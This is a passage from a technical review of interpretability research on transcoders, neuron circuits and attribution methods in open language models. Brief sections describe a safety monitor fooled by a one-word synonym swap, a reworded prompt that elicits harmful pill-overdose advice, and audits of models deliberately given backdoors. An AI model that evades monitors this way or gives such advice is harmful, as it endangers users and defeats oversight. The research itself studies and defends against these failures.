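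The effect of switching off more features also differed between model sizes. In the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, switching off ten features involved in extracting facts lowered the probability of the expected token by 0.70 more than switching off random ones did, and switching off 100 hardly increased this. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the effect rose from 0.22 with ten features to 0.36 with 100. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger models spread the work over more features. Some of the difference could come from the transcoders, since a dictionary of the same size has to cover a more capable model. In either case, the top ten features explain less of the larger model.

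### Planning an article before its noun

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used the Qwen3 transcoders to study whether models prepare for words they have not yet written. Many earlier studies counted a model as planning if a simple classifier could predict a later token from the model's activations. Hanna and Ameisen consider this test too weak, because a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 would pass it without needing to plan. They require an internal representation of a future word that causes the model both to write that word later (forward planning) and to write earlier words that fit it (backward planning).

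The main test uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which naturally end with "an accountant". The right article depends on a noun that has not appeared yet. The two smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models fell in between.

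In the largest model's graphs, features for "accountant" were already active on the word "is" and fed into features that promote saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen automatically identified such features as those that promote the planned word, or those for which the word appears in at least five of the ten text examples that activate them most strongly. Switching these features off made the model less likely to choose "an" where it had been right. Multiplying their activations by five sharply improved its performance on the cases it had got wrong, and this also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Amplifying random features did not help. Sentences that needed "a" hardly changed, presumably because "a" is the model's default.

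The feature for "accountant" could raise the score of "an" directly. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features while freezing all the others. This had a much weaker effect and harmed performance as often as it helped, so most of the influence must pass through other features. The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word. That explanation is less plausible for their second task, in which the model must choose "is" or "are" before a number. For example, "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

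Planning over longer distances was rare. Given 985 opening lines of rhyming couplets, the larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time, and their graphs contained features that represented what to rhyme with and when the line was about to end. But the models seldom chose the earlier words of the line to lead up to the rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues had found such planning in Haiku, where a feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyming word and the line leading to it. When Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 models towards a chosen word in prose, forward and backward planning both increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

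The evidence that the models plan the article is fairly strong, because the interventions changed what the original models did. But it comes from one family of models, and a similar test with Spanish articles was less successful. Hanna and Ameisen call their work the largest feature-circuit study of open models so far, but it only covers models up to 14 billion parameters. They could test Qwen3 32B only by its answers, since the published transcoders did not include it.

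### The right output from the wrong mechanism

A transcoder learns to match a layer's output, but its training doesn't require it to compute that output in the same way. Anthropic illustrated the problem with a layer that takes the absolute value of each number in its input, and data in which one point, say $(1, -1, 1)$, appears many times. The layer treats the three numbers separately, using $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. A transcoder that did the same would have three active features, each with strength 1, and a penalty of $3\lambda$. A single feature that detects the whole point and writes the answer $(1, 1, 1)$ would have a penalty of only $\sqrt{3}\,\lambda$, or about $1.73\lambda$. Training with this penalty therefore favours memorising the point, and anyone interpreting the resulting feature would wrongly conclude that the original model had memorised it.

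Anthropic also pointed out that the two mechanisms can differ only so much, because each transcoder has to match the residual stream after a single nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory has to be identical after every step are probably the same program.

This limit is weaker for CLTs, because early features can write directly to later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the problem in a small Boolean model whose true circuit is known. The CLT can turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step computations that gives the same answers. This might happen because the one-step version can use fewer active features. For example, suppose a model has four on/off inputs. Its first layer checks whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is on, and does the same for $c$ and $d$. Its second layer checks whether both answers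 are yes. When both are, a faithful CLT needs three active features, two in the first layer and one in the second. A CLT could instead give each of the 12 input combinations that produce at least one yes its own first-layer feature, which writes the correct output to both layers. Only one feature is then active at a time, and the graph would show a lookup table instead of a two-step calculation.

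The short paths that make CLT graphs easy to read may sometimes be wrong. On one analogy prompt, the average path was 2.3 steps long with a CLT and 3.7 with separate transcoders for each layer. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another over several layers. The CLT's graph doesn't show this exchange, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful if the model really works that way.

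Their own tests give mixed results. A feature's influence on another feature in the graph predicted well the effect of switching the first one off in the original model, with a rank correlation of 0.72. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected replacement. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The mismatch grew with each further layer. The sizes of the effects also diverged more when the dictionary was larger, so a better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a more faithful mechanism.

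### Paraphrases and certified bounds

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether the same features stay active when a sentence is reworded. In their example, the features read from a request about growing a dangerous culture first indicate a pathogen. When one word is replaced with a synonym, they indicate workplace culture instead, so a safety monitor that relied on them would let the request through.

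They compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording, using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both sets by the number in either. With Gemma 2 2B's transcoders, replacing one word gave an average index of 0.57, so roughly 14 or 15 of the 20 features remained. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, the index fell to 0.31, so about 9 or 10 remained. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, at 0.79 and 0.54, and were also much more stable than the SAEs for the same model.

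A change in the features need not be the transcoder's fault. GPT-2 itself changed its predicted next token after 21% of the one-word replacements, and synonyms taken from a dictionary often alter the meaning of a sentence. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between substitute and model directly. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest $\delta$ such that

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_\infty \leq \delta$$

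for every $x$ in a region around the activations that the reworded sentences produce. The double bars with $\infty$ mean the largest difference in any single coordinate. Searching for bad inputs gives a number that $\delta$ must be at least as large as, and a program that reasons about the whole region at once proves an upper limit.

Both numbers rose in GPT-2's later layers, so the growing gap isn't just the result of overly conservative proofs. The gap was generally larger for transcoders than for SAEs, which is unsurprising because a transcoder has to imitate a computation while an SAE only has to copy its input. Ladner and Althoff considered the later layers arguably too unfaithful for meaningful interpretation.

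Training against the worst cases reduced the certified bound by about 90% for an SAE in GPT-2's sixth layer and left only 13.9 features active on average. Even so, only two or three of the 20 strongest features were guaranteed to survive rewording. The proofs covered one layer at a time, because the verification methods cannot yet handle a whole language model. A small $\delta$ would rule out large errors within the region, but would not show that the transcoder and the MLP reach their outputs in the same way. Researchers can avoid the substitute's errors by tracing circuits through the original neurons, as Arora, Wu and colleagues did in 2026.

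### A change of priorities at Anthropic

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described turning away from ambitious reverse-engineering, and Anthropic's team followed a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable parts and describing how the parts interact. A complete account has proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

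Lindsey also gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. The team also increasingly has to investigate why models misbehaved in particular incidents. Methods that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more tractable than tracing complete circuits, and Anthropic already uses them in monitors for its deployed models. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

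## Circuits and outputs of raw neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model

A circuit traced through a model's own neurons doesn't replace the MLP layer, so it has no reconstruction errors. It also needs no dictionary, so researchers can trace one at any stage of a model's training. But most researchers assumed such a circuit would need far too many neurons to be useful. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford challenged this assumption with experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that neurons had looked worse than SAE features because earlier studies measured the wrong vector and scored its parts with a noisy method.

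### Activations instead of outputs

Earlier circuit studies compared SAE features with the coordinates of the MLP output. Those coordinates have no special role in the model, so a single neuron's effect usually spreads over many of them. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and the output vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) is one number among the MLP activations, but it adds 2 to each of four coordinates in the MLP output, where other neurons also contribute, so a circuit built from output coordinates has to include all four.

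Arora and colleagues compared the two choices on subject-verb agreement, a standard test for circuit methods. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each sentence opening has a counterpart that takes the other verb, in this case "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, the researchers used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 more to test it.

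They ranked neurons by an importance score, took the highest-scoring ones as the circuit, and measured $m$, the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Faithfulness, as before, places the circuit's result on a scale from 0, for the model with every candidate unit held at its average value, to 1, for the intact model. Completeness puts the model without the circuit on the same scale:

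$$ \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(\overline{C})$ is the result with only the circuit's units held at their averages, $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every candidate unit held at its average, and $m(M)$ is the intact model's result. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. If the intact model scores 4, the fully averaged one 0, the circuit alone 3.8 and the model without the circuit 0.2, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. Completeness would stay high if other neurons could do the same job as the circuit, because the model would still choose the right verb without it.

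Circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of similar quality made of MLP outputs. This may be because importance scores for activations had more extreme values, so a few neurons could account for much of the effect. The highest-scoring output coordinates were also concentrated in the model's last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly across layers.

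### RelP

Changing the vector left neurons somewhat behind SAE features. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap by changing how they scored importance.

The usual method, integrated gradients, moves a unit in small steps from its value on the counterpart sentence to its value on the original. At each step, a backward pass through the model gives the gradient, which is the rate at which $m$ changes with the unit's value. The score is the average gradient times the total change in the unit's value. Ten steps require ten backward passes, and the result is still an approximation that tends to be noisy in deep models.

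RelP (relevance patching) needs one backward pass. It treats every nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant computed from the input sentence. Like Anthropic's attribution graphs, it holds the attention scores and the denominators of the normalisation layers fixed. It also treats the sigmoid in the SiLU function, which equals $z$ times a sigmoid of $z$, as a constant.

The model's forward pass does not change, so its answer stays the same. Only the gradients are different. The score of a neuron with value $v$ on the original sentence and $v'$ on the counterpart is

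$$(v - v')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

with the gradient taken through the simplified model.

Gated MLPs need one more correction. If a neuron has a gate term of 3 and an up term of 2, the sigmoid of the gate term is 0.953, and with the sigmoid frozen, the activation is $0.953 \times 3 \times 2 = 5.72$. The gradient with respect to the gate term is $0.953 \times 2$, and multiplying it by 3 gives the gate term credit for 5.72. The same calculation gives the up term 5.72 as well, so together they get 11.43, twice what the neuron produced. The error would double again at every gated MLP along a path, so a path through five of them would get 32 times the correct credit. RelP therefore halves the gradient at the multiplication in each gated MLP, so that the credit for the two terms sums to the neuron's activation.

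Arora and colleagues used the frozen model only to choose the neurons, and tested every circuit in the original model. Testing in the original model is a stronger check than agreement with a replacement model. Like transcoder graphs, the method freezes the attention scores and so does not explain them.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

With RelP, about 200 neurons out of the model's 458,752 were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A neuron included in a circuit at two token positions counts as two of the 200. The circuits contain only MLP neurons, and the attention heads run as usual, so the 200 neurons account for only the MLP layers' share of the task.

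The comparison used public SAEs for the same model, with eight times as many features as the vectors they reconstruct have dimensions. Neuron circuits matched the circuits from SAEs trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved those SAE circuits only slightly and did not help SAEs trained on the residual stream, so better scoring helped neurons more than features. The SAE circuits could also include the reconstruction error as a unit if it scored highly enough. Some of their faithfulness may therefore have come from this error, which nobody can interpret and which neuron circuits do not need.

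The advantage over MLP outputs also appeared in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, where neurons were competitive with SAE features. It held in Llama when the researchers found circuits without the counterpart sentences, by comparing each neuron's value with zero. This matters in practice because few behaviours come with matched pairs of prompts. RelP is not clearly the best way to score everything. On a separate benchmark for finding important attention heads and whole MLP layers, its average error in Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as a simpler gradient method's.

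The connections between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 connections to pass 80% faithfulness.

They also looked at what the neurons in one of the circuits respond to. For sentences like the one about the secretaries, middle-layer neurons at the subject and the following preposition tended to represent whether the noun was plural, while late-layer neurons at the last word tended to represent the form of the upcoming verb. One neuron in layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs", and on a Russian adjective. Transluce's automatic description of the neuron's positive pole begins "words indicating qualities or categories", which does not suggest grammatical number. Another neuron, in layer 30, fires positively on the English "it" and negatively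 on various Russian nouns and pronouns.

### From Dallas to Austin

Verb agreement takes little reasoning, so Arora and colleagues also studied questions with an intermediate step. "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" requires the model to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Anthropic had traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 50 questions of the same form.

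For each question, they added up the logits of the five likeliest next tokens and kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. The Dallas question left 257 neurons. They read Transluce's descriptions of these and picked out 23 that seemed especially meaningful, which they sorted into six groups. The model's layers run from 0 to 31:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 |
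| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 |
| State | 6 | 0 to 21 |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 |

The groups match those Anthropic had found in a different model with a different method, but the group names describe some of the neurons only loosely. Of the two "Dallas" neurons, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has a description about words ending in "un".

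To test the groups, the researchers steered each one by multiplying its neurons' activations by a number between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's name. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

The strongest neuron in the "say a capital" group is in layer 23, and its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". Arora and colleagues scaled its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most of them, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model first finds the state and then takes a separate step to its capital. By contrast, in their 2023 audit of GPT-2 XL, Huang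 and colleagues found no task where changing one neuron changed the answer.

The study is good evidence that neurons can reveal intermediate steps in an 8-billion-parameter model, but people did much of the selecting. Of the 257 neurons that passed the threshold, the 23 are the ones whose descriptions made sense. The researchers had already removed 12 neurons from all their circuits by hand. Both main tasks use fixed sentence templates, which make it easy for the same neurons to matter every time. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

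### Grouping and describing neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) developed *ADAG* (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs) to try to remove the hand selection. It finds neurons with RelP as before, then sorts them into groups and has language models describe each group.

One method compares neurons using two lists of numbers: how much each prompt token contributed to a neuron's activation, and how much the neuron contributed to each of the most likely next tokens. The passages that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal either. In a sample of 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. A neuron can also affect text that comes much later. More than half the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to predicting a token was at an earlier position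 than the one making the prediction.

For two neurons, ADAG computes the cosine similarity $p$ between their input lists and $q$ between their output lists, replaces negative values with zero, and combines them with a harmonic mean:

$$\frac{2pq}{p+q}$$

If two neurons read the same tokens ($p = 0.9$) but have weakly related effects ($q = 0.3$), the result is 0.45, compared with 0.6 for an ordinary average. If they push the answer in opposite directions, the result is 0, which keeps neurons that promote an answer apart from those that suppress it. With 64 groups, almost no two neurons in the same group had entirely opposite effects on the output, whereas a standard clustering algorithm put such opposites together in about 10% of pairs.

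On eight groups of neurons from the Dallas circuit, a language model's descriptions of the inputs scored 0.77, and a human expert's scored 0.78. For descriptions of effects on the output, the language model scored 0.81 and the expert 0.65. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the language model, because ADAG kept the best of 20 attempts according to the same kind of score.

On the Dallas question, the model originally gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. The researchers switched off one automatically found group at a time:

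- Without the group labelled "capital city first token", the model answered "Texas" with a probability of 93.4%.
- Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%.
- Without a group that suppresses southern capitals, "Austin" rose to 98.4%.

Switching off most of the other groups had little effect. The procedure thus recovered the main steps without anyone selecting neurons by their descriptions, although a person still had to choose the number of groups.

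Arora and colleagues then applied ADAG to a prompt that sometimes gets harmful medical advice out of the same model. The user complains that the model's earlier advice was ridiculous, is in a hurry, and has five pills left over from breakfast. The model sometimes recommends taking all five at once. The researchers traced circuits for about 150 rewordings of this prompt, whose success rates ranged from 0% to 88.5%, and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched each group off or doubled its activations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge 50 responses. Without any change, 28% of responses were harmful:

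| Automatic label | Neurons | Correlation with harm across rewordings | Harmful when off | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 13 | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 23 | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 23 | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 51 | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |

The first two groups are a success. The 13 neurons in the first group respond to the word "pills", and without them the model usually gives the dangerous answer. The second group responds to "ridiculous", and switching it off has the opposite effect. Switching off the first group also made 21% of responses incoherent, compared with 5% normally, so the intervention did some general damage.

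For the other two groups, a safety team that relied only on labels and correlations would have got the direction of the effect wrong. "Medication safety deflection" sounds like a safeguard, and rewordings that relied on it more did produce less harm, but without it there were no harmful answers. Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" group has more to do with following instructions in general.

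The researchers also ran the same analyses on Qwen3 32B, so the method is affordable for a model four times as large.

### Whether newer architectures make neurons sparser

Neurons looked worse in 2023 partly because of the choice of vector and scoring method, but Arora and colleagues suggest that the models have also changed. They think sparse activity helps an MLP layer, and that developers have unintentionally favoured it by choosing designs that perform well. Gated MLPs may let a layer handle more features while keeping few neurons active. Mixture-of-experts models enforce sparsity by running only a few experts on each token. If this trend continues, newer models should be better suited to neuron-level study than the models behind the poor 2023 results.

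The argument is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 both have gated MLPs that are not divided into experts, so the study has no older design or mixture-of-experts model for comparison. Neurons in a layer can also be hard to understand even when few of them are active, as the one-neuron toy model in *Towards Monosemanticity* showed.

### Reading a neuron by what it adds

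Arora and colleagues mostly relied on descriptions of what makes a neuron fire. In two posts from 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap instead examine what a neuron contributes to the output. Shone did the work in Anthropic's Fellows Program.

Scoring tokens with only the model's final matrix ignores what later layers do with a neuron's output vector. Shone and Dunlap use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method to find the concepts that a model is ready to put into words.

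Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement in terms of a small push. While the model reads some text, push the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and record how the stream moves at the last layer. The matrix of all such responses is called the Jacobian. Averaging it over many token positions and texts gives one matrix per layer, $J_\ell$, which describes the typical effect of a push at that layer. The scores for a neuron with output vector $w$ are then

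$$W_U\, J_\ell\, w$$

where $W_U$ is the final matrix. Take a model with a two-dimensional stream whose final matrix reads the first coordinate as "north" and the second as "south", and a neuron with $w = (1, 0)$. Read directly, the neuron promotes "north". But suppose the later layers typically turn this vector into $(0.2, 0.9)$. The J-lens then gives "south" the higher score, which is a better account of what the neuron does to the model's answer.

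The J-lens uses an average, so it describes a neuron's typical effect, but later layers may use the same vector differently in different texts. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that some token positions also give very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average. A newer version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

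Some neurons that seem polysemantic from their inputs have a single meaning when judged by their outputs. The Llama neuron that fires for both John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel responds to two unrelated subjects, but it promotes "John" in both contexts.

### Three objections to neurons

Shone and Dunlap use this approach to revisit three reasons researchers gave up on neurons. They check their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving neurons' outputs to other layers.

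The oldest objection is that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Someone who knows the context can therefore usually identify the one concept a neuron is contributing there, which is often enough to trace a particular answer. But a neuron can still have different meanings in different contexts. The 1% figure doesn't count a neuron that promotes one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, because the activation has only one sign at a time. Nor does it count the layer 30 neuron that responds to "it" and to Russian nouns, as long as that neuron contributes only one concept on any given token. A reading based on tokens might also miss contributions that correspond to no word.

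Researchers had also found that a model's representation of a concept seems to change from layer to layer. If so, a neuron's output vector could have one meaning at the next layer and another at a later one, and people would have to translate between layers to follow a circuit. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This fits the transformer's design, in which an MLP layer's output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it. Even so, representations could appear to change if different neurons add to the stream at each layer.

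The last objection is that facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree, since many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a person can still follow how the model recalls it. The Dallas circuit fits this description. Switching off ADAG's entire "Dallas Texas" group left "Austin" as the most likely answer, presumably because other neurons also carried the information.

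The evidence that no single neuron stores the fact is compatible with the evidence that suppressing one neuron could change "Austin" to "Texas". That neuron affects whether the model answers with a capital or a state, and it matters for questions about many different states. Suppressing it doesn't remove the model's information about where Dallas is.

### Detection, steering and auditing

The second post tests whether these readings are useful for safety applications. SAEs, trained classifiers and most steering vectors need a dictionary or labelled examples. Shone and Dunlap instead use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to pick existing neurons, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, its automatic descriptions and its J-lens readings.

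For detection, a neuron's activation serves as a signal that a text contains something harmful. Neurons chosen this way generally beat searches for keywords or similar text, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. A developer with good labelled examples therefore has little reason to use neurons as the main detector. Neurons are more useful for a new kind of harm, before anyone has collected examples of it.

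Neurons did relatively better at steering. Adding their output vectors to the residual stream changed the behaviour of open models about as well as trained methods did. This fits the paper's description of a neuron as a context-gated steering vector.

To audit fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given hidden flaws, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. Some models had a backdoor, meaning that a particular trigger sets off the bad behaviour. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly much more widely, or had picked up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour from the model's weights. It works because fine-tuning largely reuses what neurons already did in the original model, so an auditor can apply what is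 known about the original neurons to the changed ones. Features from two separately trained SAEs don't automatically match in this way. The method requires access to the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

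## How far transcoder features are copies of neurons

If raw neurons can support circuits about as small as those built from learned features, what do the learned features add? Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with 13 open transcoders for models of 1 to 27 billion parameters, and found that many of the most active features are near-copies of single neurons. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) had earlier found transcoder features significantly more interpretable than SAE features.

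### Neurons on tests designed for SAEs

Mengyu Ye and colleagues had already evaluated neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They treated each MLP layer as an SAE, with its neurons as the features and their output vectors as the dictionary. One version used every neuron, and another kept only the ten with the largest activations on each token.

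In one test, a language model describes a unit and then uses the description to predict whether the unit fires on new text. These are the scores for a middle layer of two models:

| Units | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.782 | 0.817 |
| Transcoder features | 0.790 | not tested |
| All neurons | 0.710 | 0.751 |
| Ten strongest neurons | 0.772 | 0.807 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.679 | 0.656 |

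The last row shows how high a score can be when there is nothing to understand. In Gemma, the full set of neurons exceeds that baseline by about 30% as much as the SAE does, and the ten strongest neurons exceed it by about 90% as much. Most of the difference between neurons and SAE features therefore comes from weak activations.

Other results were less favourable to neurons. In Gemma, the ten strongest neurons accounted for only 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the SAE. When Ye and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise properties such as sentiment from a few units, the ten strongest neurons scored 0.768, below the random network's 0.798. One of the researchers looked for patterns in 50 units of each kind without knowing where they came from, and found a pattern in 14 of the ordinary neurons, 18 of the neurons from the top-ten version, 15 of the SAE features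 and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from features that respond to a particular word or punctuation mark.

The methods can score similarly and still find different things. Ye and colleagues compared the output vectors of 16,384 transcoder features with those of the neurons in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Only 3.2% of the features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron, while 66% had none above 0.3. The unmatched features might be simpler pieces of what the neurons compute, or they might be features that the model does not use. The comparison probably missed some matches because it used only the highest similarity for each feature. A feature that copied a neuron's negative pole would have a similarity near −1 and count as unmatched.

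### One input direction for each pole

A fuller comparison should also check whether a feature and a neuron read the same direction in the residual stream. This is awkward for a gated neuron, which has two input vectors. But as the earlier identity for the product of the gate term $g$ and the up term $u$ implies, a strong positive activation means that the stream lies along $\text{up} + \text{gate}$, and a strong negative one that it lies along $\text{up} - \text{gate}$. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these two vectors the neuron's effective encoders, one for each pole, and derive them from the gradient. When the gate is well open, the change to the stream that raises the activation fastest is roughly

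$$u\,\text{gate} + g\,\text{up}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are equal, this points exactly along $\text{up} + \text{gate}$. If the two input vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine similarity with $\text{up} + \text{gate}$ is 0.98 when $g$ and $u$ are 3 and 2, and 0.81 when they are 6 and 1. In a sample of 300 neurons from three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average direction for strong activations roughly matched the prediction.

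The approximation loses information. Suppose a neuron's gate and up terms are 4 and 0 on one token, and 2 and 2 on another. Their sum is 4 both times, but the neuron's activation is 0 on the first token and 3.5 on the second. A transcoder feature that reads only along $\text{up} + \text{gate}$ has the same activation on both tokens, so it can copy a gated neuron only approximately. Gerstner and Schütze avoid this loss by comparing a neuron's output vector with its gate and up vectors separately.

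### Counting the copies

A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if the direction it reads has a cosine similarity above 0.7 with one of a neuron's effective encoders, and the vector it writes has a similarity above 0.7 with the same neuron's output vector, allowing for sign. Shabalin and Piotrowski lower the threshold to 0.6 for some of their counts. Both thresholds are far above chance, since two random directions in Gemma 3 4B's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02. In most of the transcoders, the matching features also form a separate cluster, so the results do not depend entirely on the choice of threshold.

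Neuron features are a small part of most dictionaries but fire more than ten times as often as other features. In the second half of Gemma 3 4B's layers, they make up 7.2% of the dictionary and 53% of the features active on a typical token. Across the 13 transcoders, neuron features make up between 14% and 59% of active features in the second half of the layers. They are less common in early layers, where they make up 2.6% of Gemma 3 4B's dictionary and 22% of its active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic and so less useful for a transcoder to copy.

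Many transcoder features evidently write nearly the same output vector as a neuron but fire in different contexts. Among features whose output vectors closely matched a neuron's, the neuron's activation predicted when the feature fired much better if their input directions were also similar. Prediction was scored by AUC, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0.5 for guessing. The median AUC was 0.998 when the input directions had a similarity of at least 0.85, but only about 0.61 when the similarity was between 0.3 and 0.5.

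### What neurons do better and worse

Shabalin and Piotrowski first replaced MLP layers with their strongest neurons and confirmed Anthropic's earlier finding that the neurons alone do much worse than transcoders. In Gemma 3 4B, the reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average. In every model, their trained linear correction brought the KL divergence below that of transcoders but left more variance unexplained. Adding further trained parts reduced the reconstruction error but not the KL divergence. The comparison favours neurons somewhat, because they trained the correction partly to lower KL divergence and gave the transcoders nothing similar.

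They next tested whether single units could detect concepts, using 113 yes-or-no tasks on subjects such as sentiment, toxicity and programming languages. For each task, they chose the unit whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples. Neurons, split into poles, had average AUC scores of 0.84 to 0.88 across eight models, compared with 0.79 to 0.85 for learned features. On Llama 3.1 8B, neurons did better on 79 tasks and the smaller of two dictionaries on 15, with 19 ties. A high score does not show that a neuron represents the concept, because a neuron that responds to a related topic could also score well, and random networks do surprisingly well on tests of this kind.

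Transcoder features were much better than neurons at recognising common two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors". Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 of these phrases against difficult negative examples that contained only one of the two words. In Gemma 3 4B's first layer, the best single neuron had an average AUC of 0.89 and the best transcoder feature 0.99. The text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, while for neurons this almost never happened. Each phrase is rare, but a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of features has room to give many of them their own feature.

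This advantage depends on the transcoder's training method. In Qwen3 4B, a standard transcoder gave a matching top example for 2.6% of phrases. A transcoder trained with the Matryoshka method, which also makes the first part of the dictionary work on its own, did so for 21.7%.

The researchers also used a sorting test to compare how clear the units are more generally. A Claude model was given ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then assigned a new excerpt to one of the two units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range. The study's evidence that neurons are clear units therefore comes from their strongest activations, and it includes no systematic human ratings.

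### Three neurons for "red"

One case shows how transcoders can separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red". In layer 22, they found no neuron that responded only to red. Three neurons with overlapping meanings were active instead:

- Neuron 5039 responds to "red" and "transparent".
- Neuron 7405 responds to various colour words and the word "color".
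- Neuron 10102 responds to "red" and to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy".

A transcoder that the researchers trained themselves contained features whose strongest examples were all the word "red". Two of these were not neuron features, but a mixture of four neurons' output vectors came close to each one's output vector. For one feature, the mixture had a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for neuron 5039 alone. Neuron 5039 and the colour neuron contributed most. A person would resolve the ambiguity in roughly the same way, by noticing that a neuron for "red or transparent" and a neuron for colours are active together.

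Google's public transcoder for the same layer does not do this. Its relevant features were all neuron features, and one mixed "red" and "transparent" as the neuron does. Shafran and colleagues reached a similar view of neuron groups using matrix factorisation.

### The features that match no neuron

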